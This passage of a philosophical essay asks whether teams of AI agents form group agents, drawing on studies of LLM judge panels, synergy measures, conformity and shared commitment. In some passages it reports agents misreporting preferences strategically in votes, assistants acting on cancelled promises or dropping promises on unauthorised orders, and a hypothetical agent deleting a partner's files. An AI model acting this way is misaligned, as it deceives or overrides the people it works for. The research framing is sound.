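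So one model can produce the dilemma if its answers vary in the right way. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is unclear how much the paradox matters in practice, even for people, and argues for studying its likelihood under realistic assumptions. No published experiment appears to have measured how often panels of language models produce the paradox.

An engineer could measure how often the majorities conflict by choosing 100 versions whose test results and security warnings are open to dispute, then collecting all three judgements on each version from many samples. She would have to exclude any sample that contradicts itself, because the argument assumes consistent members. That assumption may not hold for models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models used as judges changed their preferences sharply depending on which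 pair of answers they were comparing.

Members that nearly always agree will rarely produce a dilemma, but their votes are worth less, as with copies of one model. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists reasons different models can also make the same mistakes, including shared training data, similar designs and reused prompts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges was worth only about two independent votes. If the release team's reviewers were each right 80% of the time about each condition but always gave the same answers, the team would ship 64% of good versions and 16% of versions with one fault. The team would do better on both measures with independent reviewers, whichever procedure it used.

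### Revising judgements through debate

Deliberation, which Pettit favours as a solution, may work less well for language models than for people. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that panels of models usually improved judgements, but that debates often made them worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people corrected their judgements through debate but weaker models did not. It tested panels of three and seven models, which decided by consensus, by majority, or by votes weighted by each model's stated confidence after the debate.

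A debate can also change a group's judgement without producing one that members reject. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas to judge alone and in groups. The groups were more willing to endorse harming someone for the greater benefit of others, a shift that also occurs in groups of people. If the models came to hold the new view themselves, the members have influenced one another, and List and Pettit's argument doesn't apply.

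If the release team's reviewers talk until they agree, the conflict may disappear only because one of them has given in. The engineer could check by asking each reviewer for its judgement again, separately and without showing it the discussion. A reviewer that returns to its old opinion may have accepted the team's judgement without sharing it, or may have lost the information that persuaded it. The engineer could distinguish these cases by giving the reviewer the evidence from the discussion without showing it who agreed.

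### Whether AI members vote strategically

Moen rejects the comparison between members and neurons because people act strategically and neurons don't. Language-model reviewers may or may not act strategically. If a reviewer reports what it finds regardless of what the team will do with the report, Moen's objection doesn't apply to it. In that respect, a team of such reviewers could be a better candidate for a group mind than a committee of people who act strategically.

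However, models can sometimes vote strategically. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents rank the partners they wanted and matched them by different rules. The Boston mechanism gives places to those who ranked them first, so an honest agent that misses its first choice may find its second already filled. Agents that misreported their preferences under this rule got better matches. Under a more complicated rule called EADA, misreporting often left agents worse off, which suggests that some couldn't work out a good strategy. The agents knew one another's preferences and how many places there were, which a reviewer usually wouldn't know.

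*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a way to test whether models vote strategically in elections. The researchers give a model its preferences, the voting rule and information about the other votes. A separate program calculates the outcome of an honest vote and of every other vote the model could cast. The researchers can then distinguish a model that votes honestly on principle from one that tries to vote strategically but misunderstands the rule.

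The same calculation is easy for the release team. Reviewer 2 can say yes or no to each of the two conditions, so it has four possible votes. If the other two reviewers vote honestly, the team ships the version when reviewer 2 says the tests pass and holds it when reviewer 2 says they fail, regardless of what reviewer 2 says about security. The engineer could tell reviewer 2 in some runs that the team will vote on the conditions, and in others that the team will vote directly on shipping. If reviewer 2's report on the tests changes when only the voting rule has changed, it is voting strategically.

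An instruction to be honest could prevent this, but it wouldn't by itself answer Moen, who could say that the operator gave the reviewers a preference for accurate reports and that this preference explains their votes. He could also point to the engineer who chose the procedure. But she need not be making the group's later decisions, just as a company's founder need not be making the company's. She may not know which versions will divide the reviewers, or want any particular version to ship.

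### When the coordinating agent resolves the conflict

Suppose the task board shows majorities for both conditions and against shipping, and the coordinating agent has to decide whether to ship. If it applies a standing rule that the conditions take priority, it is acting as a clerk who counts votes. A different agent in the same role would reach the same decision, and the reviewers could still change it by changing their judgements. A realist then has good grounds to call the decision the team's judgement.

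If the coordinating agent instead reads the reviewers' arguments and decides for itself, the judgement is that agent's own. It may still bind the team, as a chief executive's signature binds a company. But one member's beliefs can explain the decision, so the discursive dilemma no longer gives us a reason to attribute a mind to the group.

There can be good reasons to let a coordinating agent decide. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that majority voting can lock in wrong answers when models' errors are highly correlated. It proposes using both the debate and the final votes to decide when to overturn the majority. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports better results from examining the agents' reasoning than from counting their answers. A coordinating agent that did this well might make the team more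 accurate but also weaken the case that the team has a mind of its own.

The engineer can find out which description fits by repeating her earlier experiments on cases where the majorities conflict, changing only the votes or only the coordinating agent. If the decisions follow the reviewers' judgements on the conditions whichever agent coordinates, the procedure determines the decisions. If they follow the coordinating agent's own opinion however the reviewers vote, the team is a dictatorship of the kind the theorem allows.

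## Measured interdependence among AI agents

If a team's releases depend on how all its reviewers vote, one reviewer's vote is not enough to predict them. Information theory, which describes how much one thing reveals about another, can measure this kind of dependence. Researchers have used it, along with methods from physics and computational neuroscience, to test whether a group of AI agents is more than a collection of individuals. A positive result would not support the claim that the group is an agent unless agency and interdependence go together.

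### Mutual information and synergy

The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning X reduces our uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values that X and Y can take. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If X and Y are independent, the result is 0.

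Suppose the release team's two coding agents each choose a file format by tossing a coin, and the program crashes if the formats differ. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or.

| First agent | Second agent | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Old format | Old format | Works |
| Old format | New format | Crashes |
| New format | Old format | Crashes |
| New format | New format | Works |

If we learn only that the first agent chose the old format, the chance of a crash is still 50%, so its choice carries 0 bits about the outcome. The same is true of the second agent's choice. If we learn both choices, we know the outcome, so together they carry 1 bit. Synergy is information about an outcome that several sources carry jointly and none carries alone, and here all of the information is synergy.

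Now suppose the second agent always copies the first, and we want to know whether the release uses the new format. Either agent's choice answers the question, so the information is redundant. In general, the information from two sources has four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + redundant + synergistic

Mutual information alone doesn't determine the size of each part, so researchers also have to choose a definition of redundancy. A simpler score is the joint information minus what each source carries alone. The crashing program scores 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and the copying agents score 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Redundancy lowers the score, so a positive score shows synergy, but a negative one doesn't rule it out.

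The coin-tossing agents have the most synergy that two such choices can have, although neither agent needs to know that the other exists. The synergy comes entirely from the rule about when the program crashes. Researchers have to look at how agents' behaviour develops over time to find out whether they are coordinating.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see each other's guesses or find out the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

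Identical agents do badly in a game where their guesses must add up to a target. If the target is 137 and all ten agents guess 13, the total is 130, which is too low. If they all move to 14, the total is 140, which is too high. They can alternate between the two indefinitely unless they make different guesses. For example, they reach 137 if three agents guess 13 and seven guess 14. Human groups solve the game by settling into complementary roles.

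Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and told agents to search by guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The third prompt kept the personas and told agents to think about what the others might guess, then adjust their own guesses to complement them.

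No group received the instruction to think about others without the personas, so the experiment can't show what that instruction would do alone.

For each guess, Riedl recorded whether it was relatively high or low compared with an equal share of the target, which would be 13.7 for a target of 137. The group's error, V, is its total minus the target. One measure was how much three agents' guesses jointly reveal about the group's error in the next round, and another was how much the third agent adds to the best pair:

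I₃ = I(three agents' guesses now; V next round)

G₃ = I₃ − (the same information from the best pair of the three)

A third measure was the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting what both would guess next.

Short games can produce such patterns by chance, so Riedl compared the real data with shuffled copies. Swapping guesses between agents within a round destroys any lasting roles. Rearranging blocks of rounds breaks most of the connection between what the agents do now and what they do later.

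| Measure | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Joint predictability of the next error (I₃) | About zero | About zero | Clearly positive |
| Information added by a third agent (G₃) | Slightly positive | About zero | About zero |

Only the groups told to think about the other agents became jointly predictable in a stable way. Adding a third agent to the best pair improved prediction by almost nothing, so this predictability came from alignment between pairs of agents. Riedl attributes it to the agents all responding to the same feedback and converging on a shared approach, which doesn't require a more complicated structure.

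Synergy between pairs was least common in these same groups, but that result depends on the method. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories and used a stricter baseline of simulated agents that only follow the midpoint rule, only the groups told to think about others still showed synergy.

The three prompts did not produce significantly different success rates. Riedl also examined the first ten rounds of each game and found that neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. This fits the game, because the agents have to pursue the same total while making different guesses.

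Four other models played the game. All five are now old, so their success rates matter less than how those rates compare with the measures.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, personas | Success, thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Qwen3 agents often got stuck reasoning about what the others might be doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering it. Their groups then won more than half their games, but a combined test showed no joint predictability. Groups of the small Llama model were jointly predictable and lost at least 86% of their games. A group that keeps swinging between too high and too low is easy to predict, so joint predictability is poor evidence that a group is pursuing its goal well.

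The pairwise result doesn't hold for every model either. For the larger Llama model, Gemini and Qwen3, a third agent added significant information.

### Why few groups passed a test that they passed together

Riedl's broadest measure compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with how well the individual guesses predict it:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(each agent's guess now; V next)

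If S is positive, the total carries information about the future that the separate guesses don't account for. Only about 3.5% of the 600 groups, or about 21, scored far enough above their shuffled copies to pass the usual 5% threshold. About 30 would be expected to pass by chance. But when Riedl combined the results of all the groups, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

Both results can be correct. A group's p-value is the share of shuffled copies that score at least as high as the real group. Riedl combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over all the groups. If there is no effect, each group contributes 2 on average, so 600 groups should total about 1,200. If every group had a p-value of 0.25, none would pass the threshold, but each would contribute 2.77, and the total of about 1,664 would give a combined p-value below 10⁻¹⁶.

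A small effect spread over many short games could produce this result. The combined test is evidence of synergy somewhere among the 600 groups, but an engineer assessing one team needs that team's result, and the evidence for individual teams is weak.

The combined result also calls for caution, because Fisher's method assumes that p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there is no effect. For the small Llama model, 3.3% of groups passed the threshold, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but the combined p-value was 1. That can happen only if most of the separate p-values were high.

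A likely reason is that these agents moved up and down together. Each agent's guess then predicts the next error, and S subtracts nearly the same information ten times. Rearranging the rounds removes most of that penalty, so the shuffled copies score higher than the real groups. If so, S depends on redundancy and timing as well as synergy, and the very low p-value for GPT-4.1 may partly reflect redundancy and timing too. When Riedl removed steady trends over time as a check, S stayed above zero for all three prompts, though only narrowly for the groups told to think about others (p = 0.02).

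### How group size changes what a group prefers

A group can also end up with a preference that its members did not start with. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game. Two agents drawn at random each choose one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the prompt doesn't mention a wider population or ask for agreement across it.

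Running thousands of language models would be expensive, so the researchers first measured how likely a model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 histories its memory could hold. They then simulated populations using those probabilities and checked that the results matched games between real models. They did this for GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, with 11 pairs of socially loaded words.

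In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference the agents already had. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its groups usually settled on "African". With "straight" and "gay", GPT-4o groups and Llama groups tended to settle on "gay" although single agents preferred "straight". For Llama, this reversal appeared only in groups of six or more.

Larger groups were more predictable. These are the results for GPT-4o with "White" and "African":

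| Agents | Chance that the group settles on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Some large Llama populations never settled.

An agent with no preference in its first encounter may still favour one word after a mixed history. In a small group, luck can override this slight pull, because a word that gets ahead early spreads through everyone's memory within a few rounds. In a large group, the luck averages out and the pull decides. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large population with the equation

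dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The equation includes only the agents' memories and how they tend to respond. It correctly predicts what the largest groups do without assigning them any goal.

This explanation fits Moen's view that we shouldn't attribute a mind to a group when facts about its members explain what the group does. A large population reaches the word "African" from many different starting points, which looks a little like pursuing a goal, but a marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from many starting points. Pettit's tests require more flexibility, such as finding another route when the usual one is closed.

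*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a similar result for groups of 20 to 500 agents built on newer models, including GPT-5 mini. The chance that an agent adopts an opinion depends on how many others hold it, and follows a curve physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the rest. Nobody considers a magnet an agent, even though its overall direction lasts while individual atoms flip.

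### Groups and individuals at equal cost

Groups of agents often outperform single agents simply because they produce more text. The ratio Γ, which compares a group with the best single agent on the same budget, corrects for this, but a group could beat one agent just by voting. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, therefore compare a group with as many independent copies of the model as the group's budget would pay for. They set three levels:

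- The group beats a single agent.
- It beats a majority vote of the independent copies.
- It is right more often than at least one of the copies is.

The third level is very demanding. If each copy has a 30% chance of getting a question right, the chance that at least one of six copies is right is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. Even a perfect judge choosing among their answers can't do better than that. A group that does better must have reached some correct answers through interaction.

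When four agents saw the same difficult science questions, neither a debate nor a shared message board reliably beat a single agent. With a smaller model, none of three published ways of organising agents beat a simple vote on any of six tests. He and colleagues suggest that a message adds little when the agent reading it already has the same evidence.

The results were different when the researchers gave each agent only part of the evidence. The shared facts pointed to a wrong answer, and the agents could find the right one only by combining their private facts.

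| What the four agents did | Group's accuracy | Chance that at least one independent copy is right |
|---|---|---|
| Posted messages on a shared board | 37% | 70% |
| Debated for two rounds | 69% | 70% |
| Forwarded their private facts | 96% | 65% |

The debating agents tended to pass on conclusions they had drawn from partial evidence, and other agents adopted those conclusions without seeing the missing facts. Agents that forwarded only facts did slightly better than one agent that had all the facts and the same budget (94%).

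In another version, each agent could read only one message but could give its reading allowance to another agent. Allowing these transfers raised accuracy from 50% to 68%. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough allowance to read everything, though nobody had assigned it that role. Such agents were common with only one of the six models tested. The groups used about two thirds of their text to negotiate and wait.

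He and colleagues also trained groups on their own successful work. Over five rounds, one group's accuracy on tasks with evidence split among members rose from 51% to 89%, while its members, working alone, stayed below 18%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same tasks to choose which trained version to keep, but the members had still learned something they could use only together.

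Interdependence among agents doesn't require a further, collective agent. Two singers may be able to harmonise only with each other, but we can still explain their duet by what each of them does. When one agent reads everyone's facts and answers correctly, its own beliefs explain the answer. When all four agents forward their facts to one another, each can work out the answer for itself.

### Fitting one model to a whole group

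Some researchers start from the group's behaviour and try to reconstruct the beliefs and preferences of a single agent that would behave the same way. They use active inference, a theory in which an agent models how its surroundings produce what it observes. The model includes expectations that serve as preferences. When observations are surprising, the agent can revise its beliefs or act to make its expectations come true.

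*As One and Many* (2024) applies this to a simulated group that repeatedly chooses between three slot machines. The researchers recorded what the group observed and chose, then fitted one active-inference model to the record, much as a psychologist might estimate a person's risk tolerance from her bets. The fitted model was related to the members' own models, but not in a simple way.

Unlike a synergy score, a fitted model specifies what the group supposedly believes and wants. But the researchers built the boundary between the group and its surroundings into the simulation and chose the kind of model in advance. The fitting procedure will return preferences for almost anything that produces choices, even a biased coin. The causal-abstraction test is stricter because it also covers interventions.

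Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, combine active inference with synergy in a simulation of 100 birds. Each bird adjusts its heading to those of its neighbours, and a flock forms. They identify the flock by its Markov blanket, a statistical boundary. Once we know the state of the boundary, knowing the state of the inside adds no information about the outside. On this basis they call the flock an agent in a primitive sense.

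They then introduced a predator. Birds that sensed it fled in random directions and spread the alarm to their neighbours. A large, well-formed flock broke up faster than the less organised birds had earlier in the same simulations. Together, the birds' states also carried information about the predator's position that was not available to every bird. Maisto and colleagues call this implicit collective knowledge.

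On List's account, a representation has to guide what the agent does. Someone studying the whole flock could work out where the predator was, but the simulation doesn't show the flock using that information to escape. The flock, which is the supposed agent, breaks up when it most needs to act because the birds scatter at random.

The boundary is also weak evidence that a group has goals. According to the theory behind active inference, we can describe any system that maintains such a boundary as if it were minimising surprise, and that covers a very wide range of systems.

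### Group effects without a group agent

Riedl cautions that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition, and notes that it also arises in simple contagion. Suppose Carol repeats a rumour only if both of her friends tell her, and each friend independently tells her half the time. Each friend's behaviour carries 0.31 bits of information about whether she repeats it, and together they carry 0.81 bits. The simple score is 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.19, so there is synergy, but the three of them are not an agent.

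Markets work the same way. A sale takes place only if the buyer offers at least what the seller will accept, so predicting a sale requires knowing both figures. Prices depend jointly on thousands of traders, so the bond market would probably show plenty of synergy, although it is not an agent on Pettit's view.

We can compare several cases by the same score:

| Case | Joint information minus the separate parts |
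|---|---|
| Program that crashes if two random formats differ | 1 bit |
| Majority vote of three strangers who each vote at random | 0.43 bits |
| Rumour that needs two sources | 0.19 bits |
| Majority vote of three reviewers who always agree | −2 bits |
| Six-agent team in which five carry out the coordinating agent's decision | −5 bits |

The best candidates for agency in this table have the lowest scores. Synergy can concern any outcome, including a crash that nobody wanted, while agency requires the system to act to bring about some outcomes and avoid others.

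We could count only synergy about outcomes that matter to the group's task. Riedl does something like this by measuring information about the group's error. This excludes some irrelevant cases, but it doesn't show that the group is trying to reduce the error. Groups using the small Llama model, for example, had highly predictable errors but rarely corrected them. To show that a group is trying to reduce its error, we would still need experiments that change the group's situation.

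### Whether an agent needs synergy

Synergy isn't sufficient for group agency, and it doesn't seem to be necessary either. The tightly commanded team in the last row of the table could reliably publish good software while showing no synergy, because the coordinating agent's decision is enough to predict the release.

A defender of synergy can answer that this is the right result, because such a team may contain no agent beyond its members.

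But a team can also have little synergy because its members communicate well. Suppose again that the program crashes if two coding agents choose different formats. Before they talk, each knows only its own choice, and their knowledge has 1 bit of synergy about the crash. Once each has told the other, either can predict the crash alone, so the information is redundant and the synergy is zero. For the same reason, He and colleagues' most successful groups, which forwarded all their private facts, might show little synergy about the answer by the end, even though they did the most to combine what their members knew.

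Redundancy also helps a team pass Pettit's test of changed realisation. If each of the three reviewers would notice a failing test and stop the release, the engineer can remove any one of them and the team will keep its standard. A team in which every decision depended on an exact combination of all six members would have more synergy, but losing one member could ruin it.

Only a weaker requirement seems defensible: at some stage, the group must combine what different members know or think. Otherwise the group as a whole contributes nothing to the decision. A single measurement could easily miss this stage. A measurement taken before the members talk would show synergy, and one taken afterwards would show redundancy, but neither alone would show that a message had caused the change.

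An engineer could look for that stage directly. She could privately tell each of two reviewers whether a different condition holds for a new version, choosing the conditions so that the version is dangerous only when both hold. She would repeat this for all four combinations. If the team holds back the version only when both conditions hold, it must have combined the reviewers' information. She could then block messages between the two reviewers. If the team starts publishing dangerous versions, it had been relying on that connection. If it doesn't, she should look for another route, such as a coordinating agent that reads both reports and decides alone.

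## Shared intention and joint commitment

A team can combine two reviewers' reports even if the reviewers aren't acting together. Each may file its report because its instructions require one, with no interest in what the others do with it. Philosophers who write about shared agency mostly look to the members' intentions to explain what more acting together requires.

In John Searle's standard example from 1990, people sitting around a park all run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet. Only the dancers act together. Because the two cases look the same, Ludwig (2007) concludes in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* that the difference must lie in the individuals' intentions, and perhaps in their other attitudes.

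Searle also imagined a business school class whose members have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, which says that people help humanity best by pursuing their own interests. Each graduate intends to help humanity by getting rich and knows that the others intend the same. A second class does the same, but its members first make a pact to help humanity by being selfish. The two classes behave alike, but Searle thinks only the class with the pact has a collective intention. Tieffenbach (2013) points out in *Invisible-hand explanations* that the graduates without a pact already share a goal and know of each other's intentions, yet don't act together.

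The classes look alike only while things go to plan. Suppose one graduate finds evidence that selfishness harms humanity after all. She can simply change careers if her class made no pact, but if it did, the others could reasonably complain if she quit without telling them. An engineer who wants to know whether AI agents act together should therefore watch what they do when the plan goes wrong.

Searle holds in *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990; later edition 2010) that a collective intention is primitive, meaning it can't be broken down into individual intentions, but that it still exists in each person's head. A cook stirs a sauce "as part of our making it", and someone who pushes a stalled car could have the intention "we are pushing the car" even if he were hallucinating the other people. By the same reasoning, if an engineer secretly replaced five members of the release team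 with scripts that post plausible messages, the sixth could keep its collective intention, but nobody would share it.

Matching intentions are not enough either. Ludwig imagines three inmates of separate institutions who each dream that an angel has ordered them to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with unknown partners. They escape, plant their explosives on the same day by coincidence, and destroy the bridge. Each believes he or she is working with others, but they don't destroy the bridge together intentionally, because nothing connects their intentions.

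*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes an AI counterpart of the people running for shelter. Language-model agents needed a value that another agent held. They had access to a shared store, but nobody told them it was shared. When an agent saw another agent's entry in a listing, it went on to read another agent's entry in 213 of 215 runs, and in 280 of 286 runs of a second implementation. The agents succeeded jointly only by using the store. According to the paper, these results don't establish that any agent intended to coordinate, since each was pursuing its own task.

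### Bratman's plans that fit together

Michael Bratman thinks ordinary individual intentions can explain shared intention if they are connected in the right way. His conditions for two people to share an intention to do something together, such as paint a house, are roughly these:

- Each intends that they paint the house.
- Each intends that they do so because of both their intentions, and by way of detailed plans that fit together.
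- Each responds to what the other intends and does.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

If one person plans to paint the whole house green and another plans to paint it purple, they don't yet share an intention. They needn't have settled on a colour, but each must be disposed to resolve conflicts between their plans. In the release team, two coding agents might choose the same file format only by chance. To test this, the engineer could tell one to use a different format and see whether the other notices and proposes a way to agree.

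Members of a group can share an intention but have different reasons for acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of rival parties that pass a law together, each for reasons the other finds unacceptable. So two coding agents could share an intention even if they worked for different companies.

David Velleman raised a puzzle about how anyone can intend what a group will do. He argued that to intend something is to settle it, and one person can't settle what several people will do. A coding agent can't settle whether the team ships, for instance, because the reviewers may vote against it. Bratman replies that I can intend something that depends on others if I can reasonably predict what they will do, just as I can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if I can predict sun.

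Velleman's own solution is a pair of conditional intentions, such as "I'll switch to the new format if you will". But two agents with these intentions could both wait forever without breaking them. Another proposal is that each member intends only its own part. That seems too weak, because I could do my part of a shared walk by keeping a certain pace while tripping the person beside me. A coding agent that intends only to finish its own task could likewise delete its partner's files to free up disk space.

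Mutual responsiveness is the condition that researchers have tested most directly. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave agents different attitudes to risk and paired them in a repeated joint decision that people had made in an earlier study. The agents' choices moved towards their partners', as people's had, but the agents showed little sign of adjusting in return when their partners adjusted. How they assigned responsibility for the results was also unrelated to how far they compromised. If a cautious agent never moves and a bold one gradually becomes cautious, the pair converges although only one has responded. Bratman's condition requires responsiveness on both sides, so convergence alone is poor evidence that the condition is met.

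### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert starts from what people who act together can demand of each other. In her example, Jack and Sue are out for a walk together, and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. She is entitled to rebuke him, but wouldn't be if he were a stranger going the same way. Gilbert infers that each owes it to the other to do his or her part. She traces this obligation to a joint commitment, which comes into force only when everyone has openly expressed readiness for it and which no member can cancel alone.

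Many philosophers think the ban on unilateral withdrawal is too strict. Abraham Roth suggests a weaker rule, under which any member may revise the plan when circumstances change and the others must go along unless they think there has been a mistake. Critics also say Gilbert's account is circular, because expressing readiness to one another already seems to be something people do together.

Bratman denies that obligations are essential to shared intention. In his view, two people can raid a village together without either having a right to complain that the other isn't stealing enough. Where obligations do exist, he explains them by a general moral principle that we should meet expectations we have deliberately created. Gilbert answers that the raiders do have obligations to each other, but of a special, non-moral kind. She thinks these exist even if one raider forced the other to join.

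AI agents normally can't leave their group, but if coercion doesn't cancel a joint commitment, their inability to leave doesn't rule one out. They would still have to express readiness to commit, and it's unclear whether a coding agent does so when it claims a task because it was prompted to.

*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) distinguishes a member's ability to drop out of a joint commitment from its permission to do so. In one example, three friends have jointly committed to going to a party. If one of them decides to stay at home without telling the others, she violates the joint commitment and takes on a commitment of her own. If she instead stops answering the group chat, she also violates the joint commitment but takes on no new one. The other two remain committed in both cases. Silence would be harder to interpret in a team of AI agents, since a silent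 agent may have crashed.

A promise is simpler than a joint commitment because it binds only one side, but the same question arises of who can cancel it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, write a commitment as

c = (A, y, φ, α)

which means that agent A owes person y the action α once condition φ holds. For example, an assistant owes Alice a room booking once the agenda is final. Only Alice, someone she names, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the assistant. Her manager can't do so by default, despite outranking her.

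The researchers put six models in a simulated office chat. In each episode the assistant had promised to do something, and usually someone later cancelled it. These are the results when the operator had no policy about cancellations:

| Model | Drops a promise nobody cancelled | Acts although the requester cancelled | Drops a promise, without asking the requester, on the word of someone with no authority |
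|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 39% | 61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% | 64% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

The smallest Qwen model typically acknowledged the cancellation and then booked the room anyway a few turns later, so it seems to have lost track of the cancellation rather than rejected it. The larger Qwen model and gpt-6.1-sol made the opposite mistake, dropping the promise in 89% and 83% of runs after a colleague of equal rank directly told them to. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them, so some figures in the last column reflect forgetting.

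A one-paragraph policy on who could cancel a promise made the two larger models consult the requester, but it didn't stop the smaller models from acting on cancelled promises. Having each agent keep a written record of its commitments stopped this in four of the five models tested with it. For gpt-6-luna, adding the record to the policy raised the share of fully correct responses from 49% to 83%.

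This is evidence that some agents can treat a promise as belonging to the person who received it, at least with help. But the researchers wrote the promise into the chat themselves, and the agents owed it to people. A test of joint commitment would have two agents accept obligations to each other, and neither should drop out until the other agrees.

### Joint goals and shared plans

Computer scientists needed definitions that a program could follow, but these were not easy to find. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a standard textbook on multi-agent systems called attempts to define intention formally "the road to hell".

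Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque began with a single agent's persistent goal, which the agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. A group needs more than this, because one member may learn that the goal has been achieved or is impossible before the others do. Cohen and Levesque compared driving in ordinary traffic with driving in a convoy. If the driver behind in a convoy realises she knows the way and turns off without signalling, the driver in front may keep slowing down for her.

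Call a goal closed if someone has achieved it, if it has become impossible, or if the original reason for it no longer applies. In Cohen and Levesque's theory of teamwork, from 1991, each member must then be in one of these states:

(believes the goal is open, and wants it) or (believes the goal is closed, and wants everyone to know)

The members have a joint goal if they mutually believe that it is open, that they all want it, and that, until they mutually believe it is closed, each will either keep pursuing it or, having found it closed, try to tell the others. A coding agent that discovers the bug can't be fixed may stop trying to fix it, but it must then try to tell the others. Gilbert's account is stricter, since the agent would also need the others' agreement to be released. Under both accounts, a member can't quit just because it would rather do something else.

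Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of shared plans, published in full in 1996, doesn't require a special joint attitude. Each member intends to do its own actions and intends that the others succeed in theirs. The plan can be incomplete, and nobody has to know every detail, so the reviewers needn't know how the coding agents will repair the bug. But the members do need some agreed way to fill in the gaps.

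A coding agent that intends its partner to succeed would avoid using up the computing time its partner needs, and would help if its partner got stuck and helping wasn't too burdensome. An agent that does its own part while ruining its partner's therefore lacks this intention.

### Common knowledge over unreliable channels

Bratman's account and Cohen and Levesque's both involve more than each member knowing the plan. If E φ means that everyone knows φ, then φ is common knowledge when

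C φ = E φ and E E φ and E E E φ, and so on without end.

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in the 1980s that a group can't gain common knowledge by sending messages that might get lost. Suppose two coding agents must switch to a new file format together, because the program crashes if their formats differ. They won't switch without exchanging messages, and their procedure must never let one switch without the other.

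If such a procedure exists, there is a smallest number of delivered messages after which it makes both switch. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so she switches either way. The receiver must then also switch without it, or the program could crash. But then one message fewer would have been enough, which contradicts the number being the smallest. So no procedure can guarantee what they want.

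More acknowledgements barely reduce the risk that one agent switches and the other doesn't. If each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, the risk with a single proposal is 1%. If the proposal needs an acknowledgement, and the agent that sends it switches at once, the risk is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.99%. One more round brings it to 0.98%. Sending the same proposal three times cuts the risk to one in a million if the losses are independent, but doesn't eliminate it.

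Common knowledge also fails if every message is sure to arrive but nobody knows exactly when. A shared task board has this weakness, since an agent that reads an entry doesn't know whether the others have read it yet.

This problem affects people as well as machines. Two people who arrange a meeting by text message can't gain common knowledge of it, but we would normally say that they share an intention to meet. So a reasonable theory must require only something weaker, such as each member being nearly certain of the plan, or everyone learning of it within an hour. A team that uses a task board can meet those standards.

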